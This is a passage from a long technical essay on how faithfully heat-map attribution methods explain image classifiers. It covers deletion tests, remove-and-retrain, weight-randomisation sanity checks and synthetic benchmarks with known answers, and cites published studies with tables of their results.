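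Ra-NEM's own high score is weak evidence that its maps are faithful, because it mainly shows that training succeeded. A good score is more informative for other methods, since nothing in their design guarantees it. Møller and colleagues also measured how much of an image they had to black out before ResNet-50 changed its answer. The average was 16.8% with Ra-NEM's ranking, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. But this is another deletion test, and black was one of the fillings used in training. Ra-NEM's maps also changed less than the others when the researchers added noise to the images, which is more independent evidence, though a stable map can still be wrong.

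The training target also rewards pixels that are enough to produce the class, whereas most readers want to know all the pixels that the network used, which may include others. In the dog example, the best insertion order puts one eye first and the other eye last, although the network treats the two eyes alike. A reader of the heat map would conclude that the second eye hardly mattered.

Møller and colleagues describe deletion as the mirror image of insertion, so that improving one improves the other. This is true of the deletion curve in their formula, which removes the least important pixels first and uses the same filling, but not of the version Samek and colleagues used, which removes the most important pixels first, as the dog example also shows.

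A single ranking may not be best for every k. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking gives the best set of pixels of every size if the best set of n pixels always lies inside the best set of n + 1, but they concede that this condition is probably unrealistic for many real models. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle weakly from its saddle alone and strongly from its two wheels together, but not from one wheel. The best single part is the saddle and the best pair is the two wheels, so no ranking gets both right. In such cases, Ra-NEM's ranking is a compromise across all values of k. Its scores also only give an order, so a pixel with a score of 0.8 did not necessarily contribute twice as much as one with 0.4.

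## Whether deletion scores measure faithfulness

The main objection to deletion tests is that an image with missing patches is unlike any image in the network's training data. The class score may fall because the image is strange, even if the evidence for the class is still there. The grid-shaped maps that scored well in tests by Anani and colleagues are an example.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs then classified only 0.5% of the test images correctly, down from 76.7%. A new ResNet-50, trained on the altered photographs, classified 63.5% correctly. So most of the information about the class was still in the images, and about five sixths of the first network's drop in accuracy came from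 the images being unlike those it was trained on.

Different rankings remove different patterns of pixels, so some make the images stranger than others, which can distort the comparison. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall in the network's score to how isolated the removed pixels are, separately from the information they hold. That could give a speckled map an advantage over one that marks solid areas. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found that a common form of the deletion test sometimes rated random rankings above ones that matched the known answer.

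The damage also depends on how the network was trained. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two networks with the same design, ResNet-50. Patches of average colour badly disrupted the standard version. The other version, trained with many artificial distortions, still confidently recognised the right class when patches covered much of the image.

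### Remove and retrain

The remedy that Hooker and colleagues propose is to train a new network on the damaged images, so that they are no longer strange to it. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
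3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A lower accuracy counts as better, because it means the removed pixels held information that the new network could not find elsewhere.

They ran the test on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They used 18 ways of ranking the pixels to make 540 altered datasets, and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. Half of the datasets kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the others, but this version of the test showed little difference between the methods. The table gives the new networks' accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed.

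| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edges in the image | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Highest gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Highest SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |

Plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal at all five levels on all three datasets. With 90% of pixels removed, they also did no better than a simple edge filter that ignores the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on the birds. When the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest were removed, the new networks still classified 65.0% of the birds correctly, almost as many as with whole photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, was one of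 the few methods that clearly beat random removal.

The gradients in the table kept their signs, so pixels with strongly negative gradients were removed last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, both gradients and integrated gradients did slightly better than random. The "worse than random" result therefore doesn't apply to gradient saliency in its usual unsigned form.

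### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but it then scores an attribution of the original network by the new network's accuracy. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network relies almost entirely on the first. A faithful attribution ranks the first pixel high and the second low. When the first pixel is removed, the new network learns to use the second, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful attribution gets a bad score.

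Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of duplicate information. They reply first that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their second reply is that testing several levels of removal would reveal duplicates, because accuracy would drop suddenly once all of them were gone. The second reply doesn't help with the two pixels, because a faithful attribution would not rank the duplicate near the top.

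Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration with artificial data shows the difference more clearly than they intended. They generated 16 features that all contained a shared disturbance. Only four also contained the signal, which was about ten times weaker than the disturbance. They then removed the features in what they considered the worst order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They took this as proof that retraining gives the right answer.

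But those 12 features are suppressor variables, like the heartbeat channel in the brain recordings. The original linear model depended on them to cancel the disturbance, and the quick fall accurately reflected this. The retrained model could do without them because the four remaining features were enough to cancel the disturbance. ROAR is therefore better at finding where the information lies in the data than at finding what a particular network used.

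### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes themselves. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR removes it. The new network can then answer by seeing which side the hole is on, so the good attribution gets a very poor score.

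In real photographs, the positions of the pixels an attribution selects can reveal the class. A ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 classes using only black-and-white masks of the selected pixels classified almost 80% of the masks correctly for one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for the full photographs. This could explain how an attribution can do worse than chance in ROAR, since its holes contain clues to the class, unlike random holes.

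This problem would be worse for a weight map. A linear classifier has one map per class, so ROAR would remove the same pixels from every image that the classifier had assigned to the same class. The retrained network could then predict the classifier's output from which pixels were missing, however well the map described the classifier.

Rong and colleagues make deleted pixels hard to see by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of ⅙ each and the four diagonal ones ¹⁄₁₂ each. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing pixels together. With average-colour filling, the ranking of eight methods when the most relevant pixels were deleted first had almost no correlation (−0.01) with their ranking when the least relevant were deleted first. The new filling raised the correlation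 to 0.61.

With the new filling, retraining also made little difference to the rankings (the correlations were 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds to score one attribution method, while ROAR took more than an hour. The choice of filling also affected the results. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, integrated gradients with ordinary SmoothGrad ranked last among four versions of integrated gradients with average-colour filling, but first with the neighbour average.

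### The advantage of blurry maps

Two tests can agree because they share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper first posted in 2023, argue that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem about information. If someone alters a heat map without consulting the network or the data, the altered map can't contain more information about the network than the original did:

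I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here A is the original map, Ã is the altered one, X is the image, and Z stands for the network and the attribution method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Blurring a map is one such alteration. Song and colleagues argue that if blurring improves the score, the improvement can't come from added information about the network.

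A two-pixel example proves that a map can lose all its information about the network and score better. Each pixel is on or off at random, and the correct label is the value of the first pixel. Suppose a network relies on the second pixel. A faithful map marks that pixel, so ROAR removes it and trains a new network, which gets every label right from the first. If the map instead always marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, ROAR removes the first pixel and the new network can only guess. ROAR rewards lower accuracy after removal, so the uninformative map scores better than the faithful one.

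To test this on photographs, they blurred heat maps slightly, or replaced each value with the highest value nearby. They used nine kinds of map, three image collections and three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons for each alteration. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Using the highest nearby value improved them in 74 and 76. The exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. Among the unaltered maps, differences in blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues had already noticed, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), that smoothing their own method's maps brought its ROAR score level with the best.

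An improvement after blurring could be genuine, which makes these results less damaging than they first appear. The inequality limits the total information in a map, but a ranking can become more accurate without any new information. If a map consists of each pixel's true importance plus random speckle, averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of the speckle and may put the pixels in a more accurate order.

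The results of the random controls are harder to explain away. Song and colleagues removed parts of bird photographs chosen independently of the network, either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and then retrained the network.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
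| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A newly trained network can infer scattered missing pixels from the ones around them, but a missing rectangle may hide the whole bird. This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, which reduced accuracy to 12.4% on a different collection of bird photographs. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it seemed to remove whole objects. It may have identified the pixels the network used, but a large solid hole would have scored well anyway. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how blurry their maps are alongside the scores, and not to rank methods by ROAR alone.

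### Training the network to expect a missing patch

Another solution is to train one network to handle damaged images before anyone chooses an attribution method. Zheng and colleagues train the network further on images with random parts missing, and in testing they never remove a larger share than was missing in training. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match training and testing exactly. They divide each image into 16 patches and continue training the network with one random patch missing from half of the images. Then they remove each patch of a test image in turn and record how far the class score drops. They add up the attribution within each patch and calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the drops in score.

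The in-domain single-deletion score is the average correlation, which is 1 at best. The holes can't reveal the class because their positions are random. Every method explains the same network, which the extra training changed only slightly from the original. The training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9% and changed its class probabilities by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

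Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods, 19 of them on an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows some of the results, along with results from two tests that don't use the extra training. One removes single patches, and the other removes more and more of the image, as in an ordinary deletion test. Higher scores are better in every column, but scores can be compared only within a column.

| Method | One patch, extra training | One patch, no extra training | Increasing removal |
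|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.264 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Gradient × input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
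| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

Integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline came first of the 19, and the usual version with a zero baseline came fifth. Integrated gradients did much better here than in ROAR, but even the best score, 0.255, is low. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and so behaves almost like a linear model of them, scored 0.797 with its own built-in explanation, so the test itself doesn't explain the low scores.

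The sign of an attribution mattered as well. Taking absolute values roughly halved the scores of both versions of integrated gradients in the main test. The reason is easy to see when scores are added up over a patch. If one patch contains scores of 5 and −5 and another contains 3 and 0, the signed totals are 0 and 3, while the absolute totals are 10 and 3, which reverses the order. (For gradient × input, absolute values helped slightly, from 0.070 to 0.103, perhaps because its signs were too unreliable to be worth keeping.)

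In the test with increasing removal, absolute values always did better than signed ones. Hesse and colleagues traced this to such tests computing the attribution once, on the intact image, and still using it after most of the image is gone. When they recomputed the attribution after every step, the signed versions of gradient × input and integrated gradients scored best. Signs seem to be informative about small changes to the image but not about the removal of nearly all of it.

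The ranking hardly changed with the filling or the random seed, but it changed moderately with the number of patches. The test's main weakness is that it covers only one patch at a time. If either of a dog's eyes is enough for the network to recognize the dog, the test would score both as unimportant and mark down a map that highlighted them. Occlusion with the same 16 patches would get a perfect score by definition, so the test measures agreement with occlusion on a network that has learned to tolerate occluded patches.

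### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Medical researchers have begun to check how much these choices matter for the networks they use. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. They ran deletion tests with four ways of hiding a patch: a "black" value far below any in the scans, a "white" value far above, the lowest value in the scan itself, and attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculations.

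The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Ranking | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
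| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changed with the masking. Gradient Attention Rollout narrowly beat Grad-CAM when patches were replaced with black, lost to it when they were replaced with the scan's minimum value or with white, and tied with it under attention masking. These reversals are weak evidence that masking affects the ranking, because the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. For black patches, the intervals are 0.340 to 0.353 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.338 to 0.356 for Grad-CAM. These two methods took the top two places under all four protocols.

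The larger effect is in the first row, where random removal scored 0.512 with attention masking but 0.355 with black patches, on the same scans and network. Black patches were so disruptive that their location barely mattered. HiResCAM clearly beat random removal with attention masking, but did slightly worse than random removal with black patches. A hospital that tested its heat maps with black patches could conclude that none of them worked.

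In the malignant scan the paper shows, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, yet their scores differed widely, so looking at the maps would not have been enough to rank the methods. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the results may not carry over to a more accurate network. The study also didn't include gradient saliency, integrated gradients or an ordinary form of LRP.

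### Comparisons that survive a change of protocol

The most robust result for the methods in this comparison is that LRP does better than gradient saliency. This held in Samek and colleagues' first large test, on all three networks in *Playing the Network Backward*, and under four protocols used by Blücher and colleagues. Those protocols differed in the order of removal and in whether the filling came from random training images or from a diffusion model, an image generator that produces plausible content.

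| Removed first | Filling | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential | Training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |
| Least influential | Training images | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Most influential | Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Least influential | Diffusion model | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Two of these three researchers worked at the Berlin institutions where LRP originated, but Anani and colleagues, who reported a good result for LRP, worked elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP. Hesse and colleagues tested only a version for transformers, which tied for first place on ViT-B/16.

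Integrated gradients also beat gradient × input in all three columns of the table from Hesse and colleagues and on their artificial bird images. Grad-CAM beat gradient saliency in the same four tests. Its lead is less certain, because adding up scores over large patches does not penalize a coarse map, and because Grad-CAM had the weakest result in the deletion test by Anani and colleagues.

Whether integrated gradients is better than gradient saliency depends on the protocol. Integrated gradients came first or last in the four rankings above, lost to the plain gradient throughout ROAR, and won when Hesse and colleagues removed single patches. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) suggests one reason. It compared three methods by removing pixels in the order each method gave. With integrated gradients, the score fell fastest but then stopped falling. The paper links this to adversarial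 examples, small changes that fool a network without removing the evidence, and reports that occlusion and LRP did not have the problem. A test that emphasises the first few pixels will therefore favour integrated gradients more than one that continues until most of the image is gone.

Blücher and colleagues propose reducing such disagreements by measuring the area between two curves, one for removing the most influential parts first and the other for removing the least influential first. Damage caused only by the images looking strange lowers both curves, so much of it cancels. The resulting rankings were consistent across 40 combinations of filling, patch shape and other settings. Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and proving them correct would require a network whose reasons are known in advance.

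## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can check heat maps without a deletion test by erasing what the network learned and seeing whether the maps change. They can also train a network on artificial data for which they can calculate the correct contributions.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a map, replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. Their networks included Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 stages, and small networks for handwritten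 digits and pictures of clothing.

The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, however many layers were random. This method combines the gradient with deconvolution: at each ReLU, it keeps the backward signal only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. (A programming error caused part of this stability. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug that kept both kinds of map the same when the early layers became random. In their own tests, guided backpropagation still ignored the last layer.)

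Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In one example, a bird remained recognisable in both maps after several stages of randomisation. But the correlation between the original signed scores and those after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the image, so the image shows through whatever the gradient is. If you multiply a white digit on a black background by random numbers, you get a speckled digit on a black background, and only the signs of the scores show that the network has learned nothing.

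Plain gradients can also trace outlines when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around that pixel are on. In a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. The derivative changes where the image has an edge.

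A companion test used shuffled training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. The networks learned more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps changed substantially. But for a digit, guided backpropagation still marked most of the stroke as positive evidence, which a reader could easily have accepted as a sensible explanation.

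### Why some relevance maps ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that several rules for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also fail the test, and gave a mathematical reason. Under the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Passing relevance down one layer therefore multiplies it by a matrix of non-negative shares, which mixes the relevance a little more each time.

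Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second passes 40% of its relevance to the first unit below and 60% to the second.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts in the first unit | All relevance starts in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
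| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the result hardly depends on which unit the relevance started from. If the first unit stood for "cat" and the second for "dog", both classes would get nearly the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such tables approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting pattern into a multiple of the same pattern. The last layer, which decides the class, can then change only the map's overall strength or sign.

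This happens in real networks. For one photograph, VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images by starting the backward pass from different random relevance values and comparing the resulting patterns near the input. With α = 1 and β = 0, the cosine similarity between the patterns was above 0.99 (1 means they are the same). The common choice of α = 2 and β = −1 also converged, as did most of the other methods that alter the backward pass.

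The ε rule with a tiny ε does not converge because it matches gradient × input in ReLU networks, and the gradient's matrices contain negative numbers. DeepLIFT does not converge because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well. Using the ε rule for the final fully connected layers and the αβ rule for the convolutional ones helped only partly. On VGG-16, the later layers could then brighten or dim whole regions of the map but not change the details within them. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

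Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because the standard image collections usually show one kind of object per picture. A map that marks the object looks right even if it would be the same for any other class. This may also be why αβ rules can do well in deletion tests, since removing the only object in a photograph lowers the score regardless of how the object was located.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, as showing the input information used in the decision rather than scoring the inputs. But a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't show why the network chose one over the other.

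### What passing and failing mean

A map can also stay the same after the network's weights are randomized even when the method works correctly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so their maps can look alike.

They therefore designed tasks in which training should change where the network looks. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from one group of five classes that included the espresso. For a random network, gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs. After training, they highlighted only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer gradients, and may be so easy to pass that it can't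 separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is a set of example pictures without scores. It doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because a fully random network also differs from a trained one in its early layers, and guided backpropagation does depend on those.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Researchers often measure the change with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

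(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score, and a method with noisy maps, such as the gradient, gets an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

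Their other objection is that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the grass affect the output. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total, then by their theorem the less active group contributes as much in only about 3% of cases. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

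In the two-pixel network, for example, the output weights are both 1. Replacing them with random numbers v₁ and v₂ changes the gradient at (3, 1) to v₁ × (1, −1), because only h₁ is on there. A saliency map that drops the signs and rescales the values looks the same as before. The unchanged map is correct, because the score still depends only on the difference between the pixels.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when parts of images were replaced with blurred copies. Five of the six researchers had helped invent LRP, and deletion tests have problems too. But their argument about noise follows from the formula, so their connection to LRP doesn't weaken it. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether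 a map depends on the weights at all. The problem that Sixt and colleagues found remains, because it follows from the algebra and also appears when the network stays as trained and only the class changes.

A linear classifier's weight map passes the check trivially. It is a picture of the weights, so new weights produce a new picture. Passing therefore doesn't show that the map explains any decision. The weights of the two investments would pass as well, although they rank the contributions wrongly. (A first-layer map of a deeper network doesn't even pass fully, because randomising all the later layers ruins the classifier and leaves the map untouched.)

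### A climate problem with calculated contributions

Randomisation can reveal that a map is wrong but not what the right map would be. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a problem in which they could calculate it for every input. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values were departures from normal, and the correlations between places came from real observations. The output, which stands for the climate of some region, is a sum with one term per grid point:

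F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function Cᵢ consists of straight segments with different slopes and is zero at normal temperature. Because the terms don't interact, point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a baseline of normal temperature.

They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained just over 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for linear regression. They then correlated each method's heat map with the true contributions.

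| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient | About 0 |
| SmoothGrad | About 0 |
| Gradient × input | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion, one point at a time | About 0.8 |
| LRP, ε rule with ε = 0 | About 0.8 |
| Gradient × input for the linear regression | About 0.55 |

The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 did worse than the ε rule. It gives every grid point the same sign as the output, so it can't distinguish points that raise the output from points that lower it. In one example, the Atlantic lowered the output, but the map showed it raising the output. Mamalakis and colleagues report that this confusion didn't occur when they applied the rule to a linear model, where it marked only the points with positive contributions.

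The last row of the table comes closest to testing weights. For a linear regression, gradient × input is the weight map multiplied by the particular input, and it reached 0.55 even though the model was much less accurate. The weight map alone could not have done as well. If the true contributions were exactly linear, reversing every temperature departure would reverse every contribution. A fixed map with a correlation of 0.5 with one set of contributions would then have a correlation of −0.5 with the reversed set, and since both sets are equally likely, the average would be zero.

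### Separate answers for sensitivity and contribution

The benchmark compared the gradient only with contributions, so its score of about zero doesn't mean that it measured sensitivity badly. In their August 2026 study of the Lorenz-63 system, Higgs and colleagues gave each kind of method its own reference. The system's equations are known, so the researchers could calculate how a small change in the present state alters the state a short time later. They put these true derivatives, in place of the network's, into the formulas for the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This gave one reference for sensitivity and two for contribution, one measured from zero and the other from the system's average state.

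Each family of methods agreed most closely with its own reference. Excluding the αβ rule, the correlation between the sizes of the scores was 0.86 to 0.99 when the method and the reference matched, and 0.19 to 0.33 when they didn't. The signs of the scores distinguished the two cases less clearly, with 90% to 100% agreement for matching pairs and 65% to 76% for the others.

The match arises partly because each reference uses the same formula as the method it is used to test, so the study can't show which formula best defines contribution. It does show that, on the same network, a method can measure sensitivity accurately and contribution poorly, or the reverse. The choice of LRP rule also mattered. Scores from the ε and γ rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, compared with only 0.68 for α = 1 and β = 0, although the researchers used this setting in just one layer.

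### Shapes hidden in noise

The climate problem has no interactions between inputs, and Lorenz-63 has only three inputs. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, created image problems with known answers that include both interactions and suppressor variables, which help a model cancel noise. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains a T or an L made of four square blocks, sometimes both, on a noisy background. The correct explanation is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. There are four versions:

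- **Linear:** the image has a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background's brightness.
- **Moved and rotated:** a T or an L appears anywhere, in any of four orientations.
- **XOR:** both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

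The XOR version is especially hard for weight maps. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 for a light shape and −1 for a dark one. A network could compute |s₁ + s₂| − |s₁ − s₂|, which is 2 if the shapes match and −2 if they don't. Each absolute value works like the two-pixel network, so the expanded weights are again zero for both shapes.

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for running such benchmarks, explains that smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel outside the shape then resembles the noise under the shape.

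Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. One measure was the share of total importance that fell on the correct pixels. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases, and no method was best in every test. In the moved and XOR versions with smoothed noise, an edge filter that does not use the network outperformed nearly all the methods, though the researchers caution that the moved shapes stand out unusually clearly. Networks with similar accuracy produced very different maps for the same problem.

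### The rule in the data and the rule in the network

All three benchmarks calculate the right answer from the rule that generated the data, but a network can make accurate predictions with a different rule. Suppose the output is 2A, where A is the temperature at one place, and a network has learned A + B, where B is the temperature at a neighboring place. If A and B have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the network explains 99.5% of the variation in the output. In a month when both places are one degree above normal, the rule gives them contributions of 2 and 0, while the network gives them 1 and 1, so a faithful map of the network would get a bad score.

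Something like this must have happened in the climate benchmark. Occlusion would give a correlation of 1 if applied to the true function F, because setting one temperature to normal removes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). It gave about 0.8 when applied to the network, so the whole shortfall comes from the difference between the network and F. Mamalakis and colleagues trained on so much data to keep this difference small, and they accept that it can't be zero. But the difference was evidently still substantial, even with 99% accuracy.

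Higgs and colleagues found the same problem in a network that explained 99.99% of the variation. The state of the Lorenz-63 system circles in one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. The network's forecasts were best inside the lobes, where its attributions agreed least with the equations. Small errors grow quickly near the crossing but not inside a lobe, so a network can forecast well inside a lobe even if its sensitivities are wrong.

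In the image benchmark, Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only some of the correct pixels. In the linear version, it could use only the top left corner and answer "L" whenever the T is missing. They chose measures that penalize such omissions only lightly but still count importance outside the shapes as an error, even if the network uses the background. Their accuracy figures suggest that it sometimes does. The linear classifier was right for 89.7% of images with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, although the shapes were fainter in the smoothed images. It probably learned to cancel the noise, in which case a map that marks the background may describe the classifier correctly.

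Careful design can narrow this gap. In Yona and Greenfeld's other tasks, the images contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Neither could have reached that accuracy without using the relevant object, so a map that highlighted only the other object would certainly be wrong. We still don't know which pixels of the object each network used.

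## Networks built so that their weights can be read

Many of the faults of weight maps come from the gates and dense connections of ordinary networks. Voss and colleagues argued that a network's behaviour lies somewhere in its weights. If so, people might be able to find it there in a network without gates or with far fewer connections. Researchers have now built both kinds of network.

### Layers that multiply instead of switching

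Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the ReLU layer with a bilinear layer. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input, with weights w and u, and multiplies them:

h = (w·x)(u·x)

A class score adds up these activations, each multiplied by an output weight. Multiplying out the brackets turns the score into a sum over pairs of pixels:

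f(x) = Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖxᵢxₖ = xᵀQx

The entry qᵢₖ comes from the weights alone and shows how much the product of pixels i and k adds to the score. There are no gates, so one table Q gives the exact score for every image. But for a digit image it has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries, far too many to read. Pearce and colleagues therefore break it into simpler patterns:

1. Average each qᵢₖ with qₖᵢ. This makes Q symmetric and leaves the score unchanged, because xᵢxₖ = xₖxᵢ.
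2. Find the eigenvectors of Q. An eigenvector v is a pattern that Q only rescales, so that Qv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue.
3. Rewrite the score as f(x) = Σ λ(vᵀx)², with one term for each eigenvector. The product vᵀx measures how well the image matches the pattern, and λ(vᵀx)² is the eigenvector's activation.
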